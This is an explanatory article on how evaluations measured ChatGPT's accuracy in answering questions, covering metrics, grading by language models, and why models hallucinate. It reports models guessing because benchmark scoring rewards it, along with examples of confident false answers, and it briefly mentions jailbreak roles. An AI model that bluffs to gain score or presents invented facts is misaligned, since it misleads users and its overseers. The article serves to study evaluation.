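# ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions: what evaluations found and how to weigh them

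## ChatGPT, its model versions and the tests it is given

ChatGPT is a chat service from the American company OpenAI. It answers users' typed questions with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. OpenAI launched the service in November 2022, and it had passed 100 million users by January 2023, according to *In ChatGPT We Trust* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). People soon used it like a search engine, sometimes with bad results. In 2023 a court sanctioned a lawyer who had asked ChatGPT for precedents against the airline Avianca, because the cases in the brief did not exist.

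Researchers began testing ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. *GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the early tests, which ranged from translation and dialogue to first-year physics homework and the US medical licensing exam. A score from any of these tests means little unless the reader knows which model produced it and how the testers prompted that model.

### How a chat model writes an answer

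The model builds its answer out of tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. It takes the question and any answer so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Such models first learn by predicting the next token. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's models for conversation, using example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies of the kind human raters prefer. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, outlines the process.

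Unless the product adds a search, ChatGPT generates its answers from what the model learned in training, without looking up facts. It produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

The randomness comes from drawing each token according to the probabilities the model computes. For example, one standard test set includes a question about whether Long Island iced tea contains tea (it is a cocktail made without tea). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "No" a 60% probability of being the first word of its answer, "Yes" 30% and "Sometimes" 10%. On a single try, it will probably start correctly, but the chance that it starts with "No" in each of five fresh conversations is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. The first word also affects the rest of the answer, because the model computes each later token from text that includes it, so an answer that begins with "Yes"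 tends to continue with reasons for yes.

Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The model's raw output for each token *i* is a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the iced tea probabilities stay at 60, 30 and 10%. Setting T to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, giving 78, 20 and 2%. Setting T to 2 flattens them to 47, 33 and 19%. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%, so the model should always give the same answer, though in practice hosted models still vary somewhat. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily right. If "Yes" had been the most likely first word, a temperature near zero would have produced the wrong answer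 nearly every time.

Shen and colleagues kept the default temperature of 1. Because answers vary from run to run at that setting, they asked the model each question five times and reported averages.

Since 2024 OpenAI has also offered reasoning models, which write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The loop is the same, but the model may produce a large number of tokens before the answer. A separate setting, reasoning effort, controls how much of this working the model does.

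### The product and the models behind it

The model behind ChatGPT receives the user's question along with hidden instructions from OpenAI, called the system prompt, which come first. The app may also add web search results or notes from earlier conversations, and it may choose which model answers. OpenAI described GPT-5, the default from August 2025, as a "single auto-switching system" in its *Model Release Notes*. From March 2026, paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, which did not appear in the model menu.

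Programmers can also use the models outside the app, through OpenAI's application programming interface (API). A program sends the name of a model, some messages and a few settings, and gets text back. The tester decides what the system message contains and whether the model has any tools. Most papers that report results for "ChatGPT" tested a model through the API and did not use the app.

Shen and colleagues' study is a good example, and more careful than many. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, from 1 March 2023, and gpt-4-0314, from two weeks later. Both are snapshots, meaning dated versions that OpenAI does not update. For their main test they left the system message blank. Other researchers could therefore repeat the work for as long as OpenAI offered the snapshots, but the conditions differed from those in the app, where the system message was not blank. This difference probably matters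 a fair amount, because correctness changed in another part of the study when the researchers used the system message to give the model a role. Benign roles such as "expert" improved correctness, while malicious roles and "jailbreak" roles, which people write to get round a model's safeguards, generally reduced it.

Many papers from 2023 use "ChatGPT" to mean only the model gpt-3.5-turbo and compare it with GPT-4. This adds to the confusion because the ChatGPT service offered both models.

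More recently, OpenAI has used one name for two different models. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, from August 2026, introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats. Another version kept the same name in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT meant for longer professional tasks and for programming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of use happens there. It ran its capability tests at the highest settings to find an upper bound, so the capability scores come from a setting that most conversations don't use.

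### Versions from 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Model | Place in the line |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT's first model, and the usual subject of 2023 papers |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Limited access at first |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Left ChatGPT in February 2026, with no change to the API at that time |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Switches between quick answers and longer reasoning |
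| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | For paid plans at launch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Sol and Luna reached ChatGPT's Chat tab in October; Astra was already there |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Astra for the hardest projects, Sol for everyday work |

In December 2026, the model a ChatGPT user gets depends on their plan and the reasoning option they choose. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the Chat tab, which is used for ordinary conversations, began moving to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. GPT-6 Luna began rolling out a day later to the Free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. The slower "Pro" reasoning option stayed on GPT-6 Astra.

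OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 in Work, Codex and the API, as it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Within about a week, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation started to arrive in the Chat tab, as Levytam reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026). Free and Go users do not get it for now, and OpenAI has given no date, according to Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026). In early December, a question typed into the Chat tab normally goes to GPT-6.2 Sol on the higher paid plans and to GPT-6 Luna on the others. The GPT-5.6 models leave ChatGPT on 23 December, according to Sina's Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026).

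Anyone who opens ChatGPT to check a finding from 2023 is therefore testing a different model from the one in the paper.

### Four kinds of question

Researchers sort question-answering tests by the form of the answer, and Shen and colleagues used all four common kinds. The iced tea question is yes/no. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list. In one example, it has to choose what matters most for runners in a race: having fun, receiving respect, trying their best or winning. The reference answer, which graders count as right, is trying their best. That question comes with a passage, and without it "winning" would look at least as good.

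To answer an extractive question, the model copies text from a passage. For example, it might read a passage in which the quarterback Cam Newton wins an award, then have to say who plays quarterback for the Panthers. The answer is "Cam Newton". The model answers an abstractive, or free-form, question in its own words. One such question, from a test set of common misconceptions called TruthfulQA, is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The reference answer is that nothing in particular happens, which a model can correctly express in many ways.

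Results on one kind of question don't carry over to another. Random guessing gets about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right, a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions, and almost none of the free-form ones. Performance also differs by question type on real exams. Mao and colleagues describe a chemistry test in which ChatGPT got 44% of the closed questions right, against a student average of 69%, and did worse than the weakest student on the open ones.

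Testers also decide whether to put worked examples in the prompt. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only an instruction and the question. In few-shot testing, the prompt first gives a few other questions with their answers. For the iced tea question, these might be two questions about other drinks, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". The examples do not change the model itself. They are part of the text it continues, and they show the task and the expected form of the answer.

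Including worked examples in the prompt often raises scores, but not always. Liu and colleagues cite a test on assessing suicide risk in which ChatGPT reached 73% accuracy without examples and did worse with them. A smaller model trained specifically for the task reached 86%. Shen and colleagues used no examples, reasoning that average users may not know the technique. That seems right for a study of what the public gets. Someone who wants to know the best a model can do would test it both ways, and would not compare one paper's score with examples to another's score without them.

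### Accuracy, same-answer rate and all-correct rate

Suppose a tester puts four multiple-choice questions to one model, four times each, and starts a fresh conversation every time.

| Question | Reference answer | The four replies | Same answer every time | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C, C, C, C | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B | D, D, D, D | Yes | No |
| 3 | A | A, A, A, C | No | No |
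| 4 | D | D, B, D, D | No | No |

A press release could quote any of three figures for these sixteen answers. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference answer. Ten of the sixteen do, so accuracy is 62.5%. The same-answer rate is the share of questions that get the same answer on every repeat, right or wrong. Questions 1 and 2 do, so the rate is 50%. The all-correct rate is the share of questions answered correctly on every repeat. Only question 1 is, so the rate is 25%.

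Question 2 is the dangerous one for a user, because someone who doubts the answer and asks again will get D again and could easily take the agreement for confirmation. A program that replied "C" to everything would have a same-answer rate of 100% but an accuracy of 25% on these four questions. The all-correct rate is the strictest of the three measures because it can never be higher than either of the others. Extra repeats can lower it but never raise it, so it should be reported with the number of repeats. When OpenAI launched its o3-pro model in June 2025, it used a similar measure called "4/4 reliability", which counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts.

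Average accuracy over several runs doesn't show how consistent a model is. One model could average 60% over five runs by always getting the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, while another could do so by getting each question right in three of the five runs. The first has an all-correct rate of 60% and the second has a rate of zero. Most people would rather work with the first, since they can at least learn which questions not to ask it.

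Reliability is broader than any of these rates. A reliable model answers correctly, does so every time the question is repeated, and declines when no answer can be given. Shen and colleagues defined reliability as correctness plus the ability to identify unanswerable questions, which leaves out repetition. Neither the same-answer rate nor the all-correct rate measures whether a model declines when it should. If the table had a fifth question and none of its four options were correct, a reliable model would not choose a letter.

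## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

Anyone testing a model first has to choose the questions and decide what counts as a right answer. Either choice can change the score by more than the gap between two generations of models.

### Old questions and new ones

Many testers start from questions that other people wrote. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or published test sets, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material.

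Reusing questions saves work and lets the tester compare a new model with older ones. But an easily available set may not represent the questions a user cares about. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model performs with larger ones. Reused questions may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

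Old question sets also contain wrong reference answers. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked by hand more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets built on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and things. On average, only 57% of the question-answer pairs were correct. One question asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the reference answer is a year, 2005. Another asks who is president of Peru "now" and expects Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a model that names the current president is marked wrong. The team sampled only 60 questions from most of the sets, so the figure for any single set is rough. They found 30% correct for GrailQA, but sampling error alone puts the true figure anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

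Writing new questions avoids some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write questions from the database Wikidata, ran a database query to confirm each answer, and discarded the questions that failed this check. They then checked 300 of the remaining questions by hand and found 289 correct. A new set has no earlier scores, however, so a tester who uses one has to run every model in the comparison on it.

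For questions with a short list of possible answers, whatever their source, the tester also has to know the base rate, meaning how common each correct answer is in the set. If "no" is correct for 63% of the questions in a yes/no test, a program that always prints "no" scores 63%. Tan, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?*, found that ChatGPT got 62.92% of their yes/no questions right. That would be modestly better than guessing if the correct answers were evenly split, but no better than always printing "no" if 63% of them were "no". GPT-3, an older model, scored 39.96% on the same questions, which is worse than tossing a coin. It may have favoured the rarer answer, or many of its replies may have contained no clear yes or no. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, so a paper should also give the share of "yes" among the reference answers and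 among the model's replies.

### How many questions

One of the first evaluations of ChatGPT shows how a small sample can make a score unreliable. In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) tested it on 30 questions from EntailmentBank, a set of questions that call for deduction. It got 28 right, which they reported as 93.3%. OpenAI had not yet opened an API for ChatGPT, so the team had to work in the chat window and tried only those 30 questions. The best system trained for the task had reached 86.5% on the full set, but with so few questions, ChatGPT's higher score is weak evidence that it was ahead.

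Another 30 questions from the same set would probably have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range whose method of calculation captures the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. In the textbook formula, p is the score and n is the number of questions:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 28 out of 30 this gives 84% to 102%, and no model can get 102% of its answers right. The Wilson interval works better on small tests. It contains every true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the result, and its formula, with z = 1.96, is:

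[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 79% to 98%. The older system's 86.5% is well inside it, so the 30 questions do not show that ChatGPT was better.

The textbook formula also fails when a model gets everything right. ChatGPT solved all 30 of the letter-string analogies that Bang and colleagues set it, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. The choice matters much less with a few hundred questions. *Estimating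 Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 264 successes in 300, where the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

For a model that scores 80%, the Wilson interval narrows like this:

| Number of questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% |
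| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |
| 10,000 | 79% to 81% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many questions.

Comparing two models is harder still. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points. The calculation uses invented but reasonable inputs and assumes that both models answer the same questions and that the tester compares them question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so this paired comparison removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions.

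Questions that share a passage provide less evidence than the same number of separate questions, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

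A confidence interval accounts only for random variation from sampling, not for errors in the reference answers or the grading.

### Exact match, F1 and ROUGE-L

The simplest grader is exact match, in which a program checks whether the reply and the reference answer are identical, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It is fast and gives the same result every time, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it for at least some of their scoring. Exact match suited older systems that output only a name or a date. ChatGPT tends to answer in sentences or paragraphs, which fail the match even when they contain the correct name or date.

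F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Take the question about the Panthers' quarterback, whose reference answer is "Cam Newton", and the reply "The Panthers' quarterback is Cam Newton". Two of the six words in the reply are in the reference, so precision is 2/6. Both words of the reference are in the reply, so recall is 2/2. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

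That gives an entirely correct answer a score of 50%. The wrong answer "Cam Jones" also gets 50%, because one of its two words matches.

Bahak, Taheri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System*, show how much a score depends on the measure. They gave ChatGPT passages and questions from SQuAD 1.1, a well-known extractive test, and told it to reply with the answer only. It scored 44.4% by exact match, 67% by F1 and 87% by recall. Recall is the most generous of the three because extra words don't lower the score. Comparing one paper's recall with another's exact match could easily suggest a difference between models where there is none.

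ROUGE-L, a measure often used for summaries, takes account of word order. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the reference answer, even if other words come between them, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the reference answer to the knuckle-cracking question is "Nothing in particular happens". The reply "Something in particular happens" contradicts it but scores 75%, because three of the four words match in order. The reply "It's harmless" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference answer.

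Bang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 50 conversations in which it had to use facts they supplied. Human judges thought its replies were high quality, but its ROUGE-L score was 18.6, against 40.0 for the best system trained on the task. The researchers suspected that the replies were longer than the reference replies and included extra facts ChatGPT had learned in training.

### Grading about 190,000 questions by program

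Because word-matching graded ChatGPT's answers so poorly, most early question-answering tests relied on people to grade them, which kept the tests small. Tan and colleagues wrote a program that could grade answers to about 190,000 questions. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT could replace specialised systems that answer questions from a knowledge base, a database of facts such as a knowledge graph. They took their questions from eight existing datasets, six in English and two multilingual. They tested the gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 snapshot of ChatGPT and compared it with GPT-4, three older OpenAI models and another language model, FLAN-T5. All the models answered from memory, with no database or search.

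With so many questions, sampling error on the overall score is only about 0.2 percentage points. But more than half of the questions come from one dataset, KQApro, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on that dataset.

To grade a reply, the program parses its grammar and pulls out the noun and verb phrases as candidate answers. For "The Panthers' quarterback is Cam Newton", the candidates would include "Cam Newton" and "The Panthers' quarterback". The program then lists the reference answer along with any other names Wikidata gives for the same thing, in several languages. If a candidate exactly matches any name on this list, the program marks the reply correct.

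If there is no identical pair, the program looks for a close one. A small language model called multilingual BERT turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures their similarity, and reaches 1 when they point the same way:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

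The program accepts the reply if its best-matching pair scores above 0.78. It skips this step for numbers, dates and yes/no answers, presumably because a wrong answer can closely resemble the right one, as 1988 resembles 1987.

To choose the threshold, Tan and colleagues checked the models' replies to 3,000 questions by hand. They tried values from 0.38, the lowest similarity between any reference answer and one of its own aliases, up to 1. With a lower threshold, the program accepts more wrong answers but rejects fewer right ones phrased in unfamiliar words. Without the similarity step, it wrongly rejected 3.89% of replies on average. At 0.78, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances together came to 2.71%.

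That error rate is low for such a simple grader, but it may be slightly understated, since the team appears to have measured it on the same 3,000 questions it used to pick the threshold. The matching rule also has a weakness, since one matching phrase is enough. A reply that named two quarterbacks would count as right if either was Newton.

The table shows the overall results in per cent. The last column gives the share of sampled question-answer pairs that Zhang and colleagues judged correct in their audit, which covered seven of the eight datasets.

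| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Best specialised system | Pairs correct in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQApro | 48 | 57 | 94 | 67 |
| CWQ | 64 | 71 | 72 | 49 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 43 | 55 | 33 | 38 (with version 1.0) |
| GrailQA | 47 | 51 | 76 | 30 |
| MKQA | 44 | 59 | 46 | Not audited |
| QALD-9 | 46 | 57 | 68 | 62 |
| GraphQuestions | 53 | 63 | 32 | 70 |
| WebQSP | 84 | 90 | 73 | 52 |

Scores for LC-QuAD 2.0, QALD-9 and GraphQuestions are F1; the others are accuracy.

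ChatGPT beat the best specialised system on three datasets and GPT-4 did so on four, but the systems were not tested under the same conditions. A specialised system typically turns the question into a query and looks the answer up in a database, while ChatGPT had to answer from memory. In a later experiment, GPT-4o got 54.2% of Zhang and colleagues' new questions right from memory and 84.9% right when the prompt included the relevant facts, which suggests that this difference matters a lot. The grading, however, favoured ChatGPT and GPT-4, because Tan and colleagues copied the specialised systems' scores from a leaderboard and did not run those systems' answers through their own, more forgiving grader.

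GPT-4's 90% on WebQSP is surprising, because an audit found that barely half of the sampled question-answer pairs were correct. Such a high score is possible partly because the audit also counted ambiguous questions and incomplete answer lists as faults, and a reply can still match the reference answers in those cases. Contamination may also contribute. The grader's 2.71% error rate is too low to include many of these faults, so the people who checked the 3,000 questions probably assumed the reference answers were correct. The same caution applies to the study's scores by language, by type of reasoning and under rewording.

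### People and language models as graders

Researchers check automatic graders against human ones, but human graders also disagree with each other. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had two people independently look up the facts and judge 400 short factual answers. They disagreed on 44 (11%), so an automatic grader that matched one of them perfectly would still have differed from the other on those 44. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74.

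The common alternative now is to have a second language model grade the answers. The tester gives this "judge" the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asks whether the reply is correct. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a model as judge, but the practice has since become standard.

Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of answer. They are very good with whole numbers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge agreed with a rule-based grader on 99.31% of about 70,000 replies. The comparison covered only the three-quarters of replies from which the rules could extract a final answer. For factual answers in words, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a judge was right 92% of the time on short answers and 94% on long ones.

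Legal answers were harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Most of its errors were too strict. It rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in only 0.9%. As a result, it marked 62% of GPT-4o's answers correct, compared with 72% for the human graders.

Feng and colleagues found the same strictness in judges that graded old answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three other systems. Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, and a program that searched for the reference answer anywhere in the reply rejected 28%. The three judges withheld 16 to 20% of the credit due to correct answers, and gave wrong answers 3 to 7% of full credit. Much of the strictness came from incomplete lists of reference answers, since a judge given only the list tends to reject a correct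 answer that is missing from it. The researchers built a grader that also used facts from Wikipedia, which reduced the withheld credit to 8%. However, a plain yes-or-no judge did better on answers that the dataset's labels marked correct.

Judges can be too lenient with the strongest recent models, whose wrong answers may be more convincing. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested judges on answers to riddles from many communities and found that they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But two judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Individual judges also rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. The two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which limits how much adding a second judge helps.

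A language model that grades human answers well may do worse at grading answers written by models. *BenGER* (2026) tested statistically whether a language model could replace an expert in grading German legal reasoning. When compared with a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models.

If the tester knows how often the judge errs, the score can be corrected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the method. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's average score is then:

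p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 40% then scores 54%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. The judge has made the weak model look better and the strong one worse, and has cut a gap of 50 points to 30. Rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

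In the legal test, the judge accepted 85% of the right answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. Using the formula to correct for the judge's errors raises the score from 62% to 72%.

Someone has to grade a sample by hand to find q₁ and q₀. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets the same requirement for tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Since judges' error rates vary with who or what wrote the answers, the sample should include replies from every model in the comparison. It also needs to be fairly large, because 30 hand-graded replies per model would leave the judge's error rates as uncertain as ChatGPT's score on EntailmentBank.

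## Testing factual accuracy and whether the model admits it cannot answer

In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT gives wrong answers to factual questions and whether it answers questions that have no answer.

### Accuracy by task and subject

The researchers began with about 10,400 questions from ten existing datasets. To compare subjects, they used a program to group the questions by topic and dropped any it could not place with at least 50% probability. This left 5,695 questions, which they sorted into eight domains: history, law, medicine, science, social science, technology, recreation (including music, literature and film) and a catch-all called general works. Since the filter removed almost half the questions, the scores describe questions with a clear subject and might have been different on the full sets.

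Averaged over five runs, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the five yes/no and multiple-choice sets ranged from 76.6% for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, to 91.6%. On the extractive questions from the first version of SQuAD, the model had an F1 score of 69.0%, close to the 67% that Bahak and colleagues measured. It scored only 44.1% on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the questions in the sample have no answer in the passage. Its free-form answers scored 49.7 by ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. With a system message telling the model it was an assistant, it scored 28.5 on TruthfulQA and 20.6 on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. ROUGE-L gives such low scores to correct answers worded differently from the reference that these last figures are a poor measure of how often the model was right.

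The comparison between subjects is more useful because it measures each subject against the average for the same kind of task. The table gives the difference from that average, in percentage points, for the weakest and strongest of the subjects the researchers singled out.

| Domain | Yes/no | Multiple-choice | Extractive | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −3.18 | −1.62 | −11.97 | −4.29 |
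| Recreation | +3.21 | +0.15 | +18.31 | +4.09 |

Part of the 11.97-point shortfall on extractive law questions may come from the mix of datasets, since a subject with many questions from SQuAD 2.0 would score low on extraction for that reason alone. But law was below average on most of the datasets, so the mix probably doesn't explain everything. The gaps of one or two points could easily be chance. Technology, the smallest domain, had only 165 questions across all four tasks.

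GPT-4 did only slightly better overall than the earlier model. It answered a random 1,000 of the questions because OpenAI limited how much each user could spend. On CommonsenseQA it scored 79.0%, a gain of 2.4 points, but a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 105 questions from that set, far too few to establish a difference of that size.

To find out why answers failed, the researchers read all five of GPT-3.5's answers to each of 100 randomly chosen questions. The most common fault was hallucination, or presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, which they found in 6.8% of the answers. Another 4.8% were careless, 3.8% confused who or what the question referred to, and 3.4% showed a lack of knowledge. In one hallucination, the model wrote that a victim of domestic violence in the United States can choose to drop the charges. The prosecutor makes that decision, and a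 victim who believed the model could make serious plans based on a false claim.

### Questions that have no answer

Of the 5,695 questions, 410 could not be answered. SQuAD 2.0 supplied 356 of them, each paired with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The other 54 came from TruthfulQA and include some to which nobody knows the answer. ChatGPT named Mozart when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", although the composer is unknown.

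GPT-3.5 recognised 26.63% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-4 only 14.29%. GPT-4 was tested on a sample of 1,000 questions, of which about 72 would have been unanswerable, so its figure has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 24%. GPT-3.5 was tested on all 410 unanswerable questions, and its interval is 23 to 31%. GPT-4 was therefore probably worse at recognising them, by an uncertain amount. It also declined to answer fewer of the answerable questions (0.28%, against 1.69% for GPT-3.5). This suggests that GPT-4 was more inclined to answer any question, which doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

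When ChatGPT declined to answer an answerable question, it seldom cited its own lack of knowledge. It most often replied that the question or passage did not mention the necessary information. One multiple-choice question asked which brand to look for when buying tweed, and only one of the options, Eddie Bauer, was a brand. ChatGPT replied that none of the options was correct.

Shen and colleagues then tried four benign system messages, which described the model as an assistant, an expert, an expert who thinks step by step, or an expert who refuses questions that cannot be answered. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, these messages raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 points from 79.4%. But a message calling the model a "bad assistant" also raised it by 1.3 points, so some of the gain may have come from having any system message.

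The instruction to refuse had a small effect. It raised the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised from 26.63% to 29.36%, or about 11 more out of 410. The model's F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 44.1% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by about a point. Nearly all the other system messages made it worse at recognising unanswerable questions. The benign ones reduced hallucinations overall, but the remaining false answers were often more convincing. For example, when asked which states are more obese than West Virginia, the model prompted to act as a step-by-step expert gave specific but fake numbers and attributed them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

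### Where false answers come from

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to both pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the way researchers score the finished model.

Models can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as the spelling of common words. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so a model can only guess it unless the date was in its training text. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

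Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts as "true" every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

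err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays |V| / |E| is also small, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones at roughly twice its sorting error rate or more.

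The theory also predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

The bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, so it does not prove that ChatGPT must hallucinate. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. Developers tune their models after pretraining, often to reduce hallucinations, and they could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring tests works against this.

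### When a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, where the model declines to answer or admits that it doesn't know. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when its guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that have the same knowledge. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing, and that a guess at any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. Model A scores 60. Model B guesses four more correctly and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers.

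A penalty for errors changes the ranking. If each wrong answer costs p points, the expected score for answering becomes:

c − p(1 − c)

Abstaining still earns zero, so answering pays only when this is positive. Collecting the terms in c gives c(1 + p) > p, and therefore:

c > p / (1 + p)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
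| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1, Model A still scores 60 and Model B falls to 28. On multiple-choice tests with four options, a penalty of 1/3 makes blind guesses score zero on average.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much it would harm the user. Someone settling a pub argument might accept a penalty of 1 or less, but a lawyer who needs real precedents would want one well above 9. Testers should choose the penalty before they see the results, because a different choice can change which model ranks first. They should also state it in the prompt, because it determines how confident the model should be before it answers.

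Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the many tests that dominate the leaderboards still reward guessing, so they want to change how those tests are scored. The arithmetic behind the incentive is sound, but it is harder to establish how much of a given model's guessing comes from it. Developers also tune their models on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident answers regardless of how tests are scored.

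### SimpleQA

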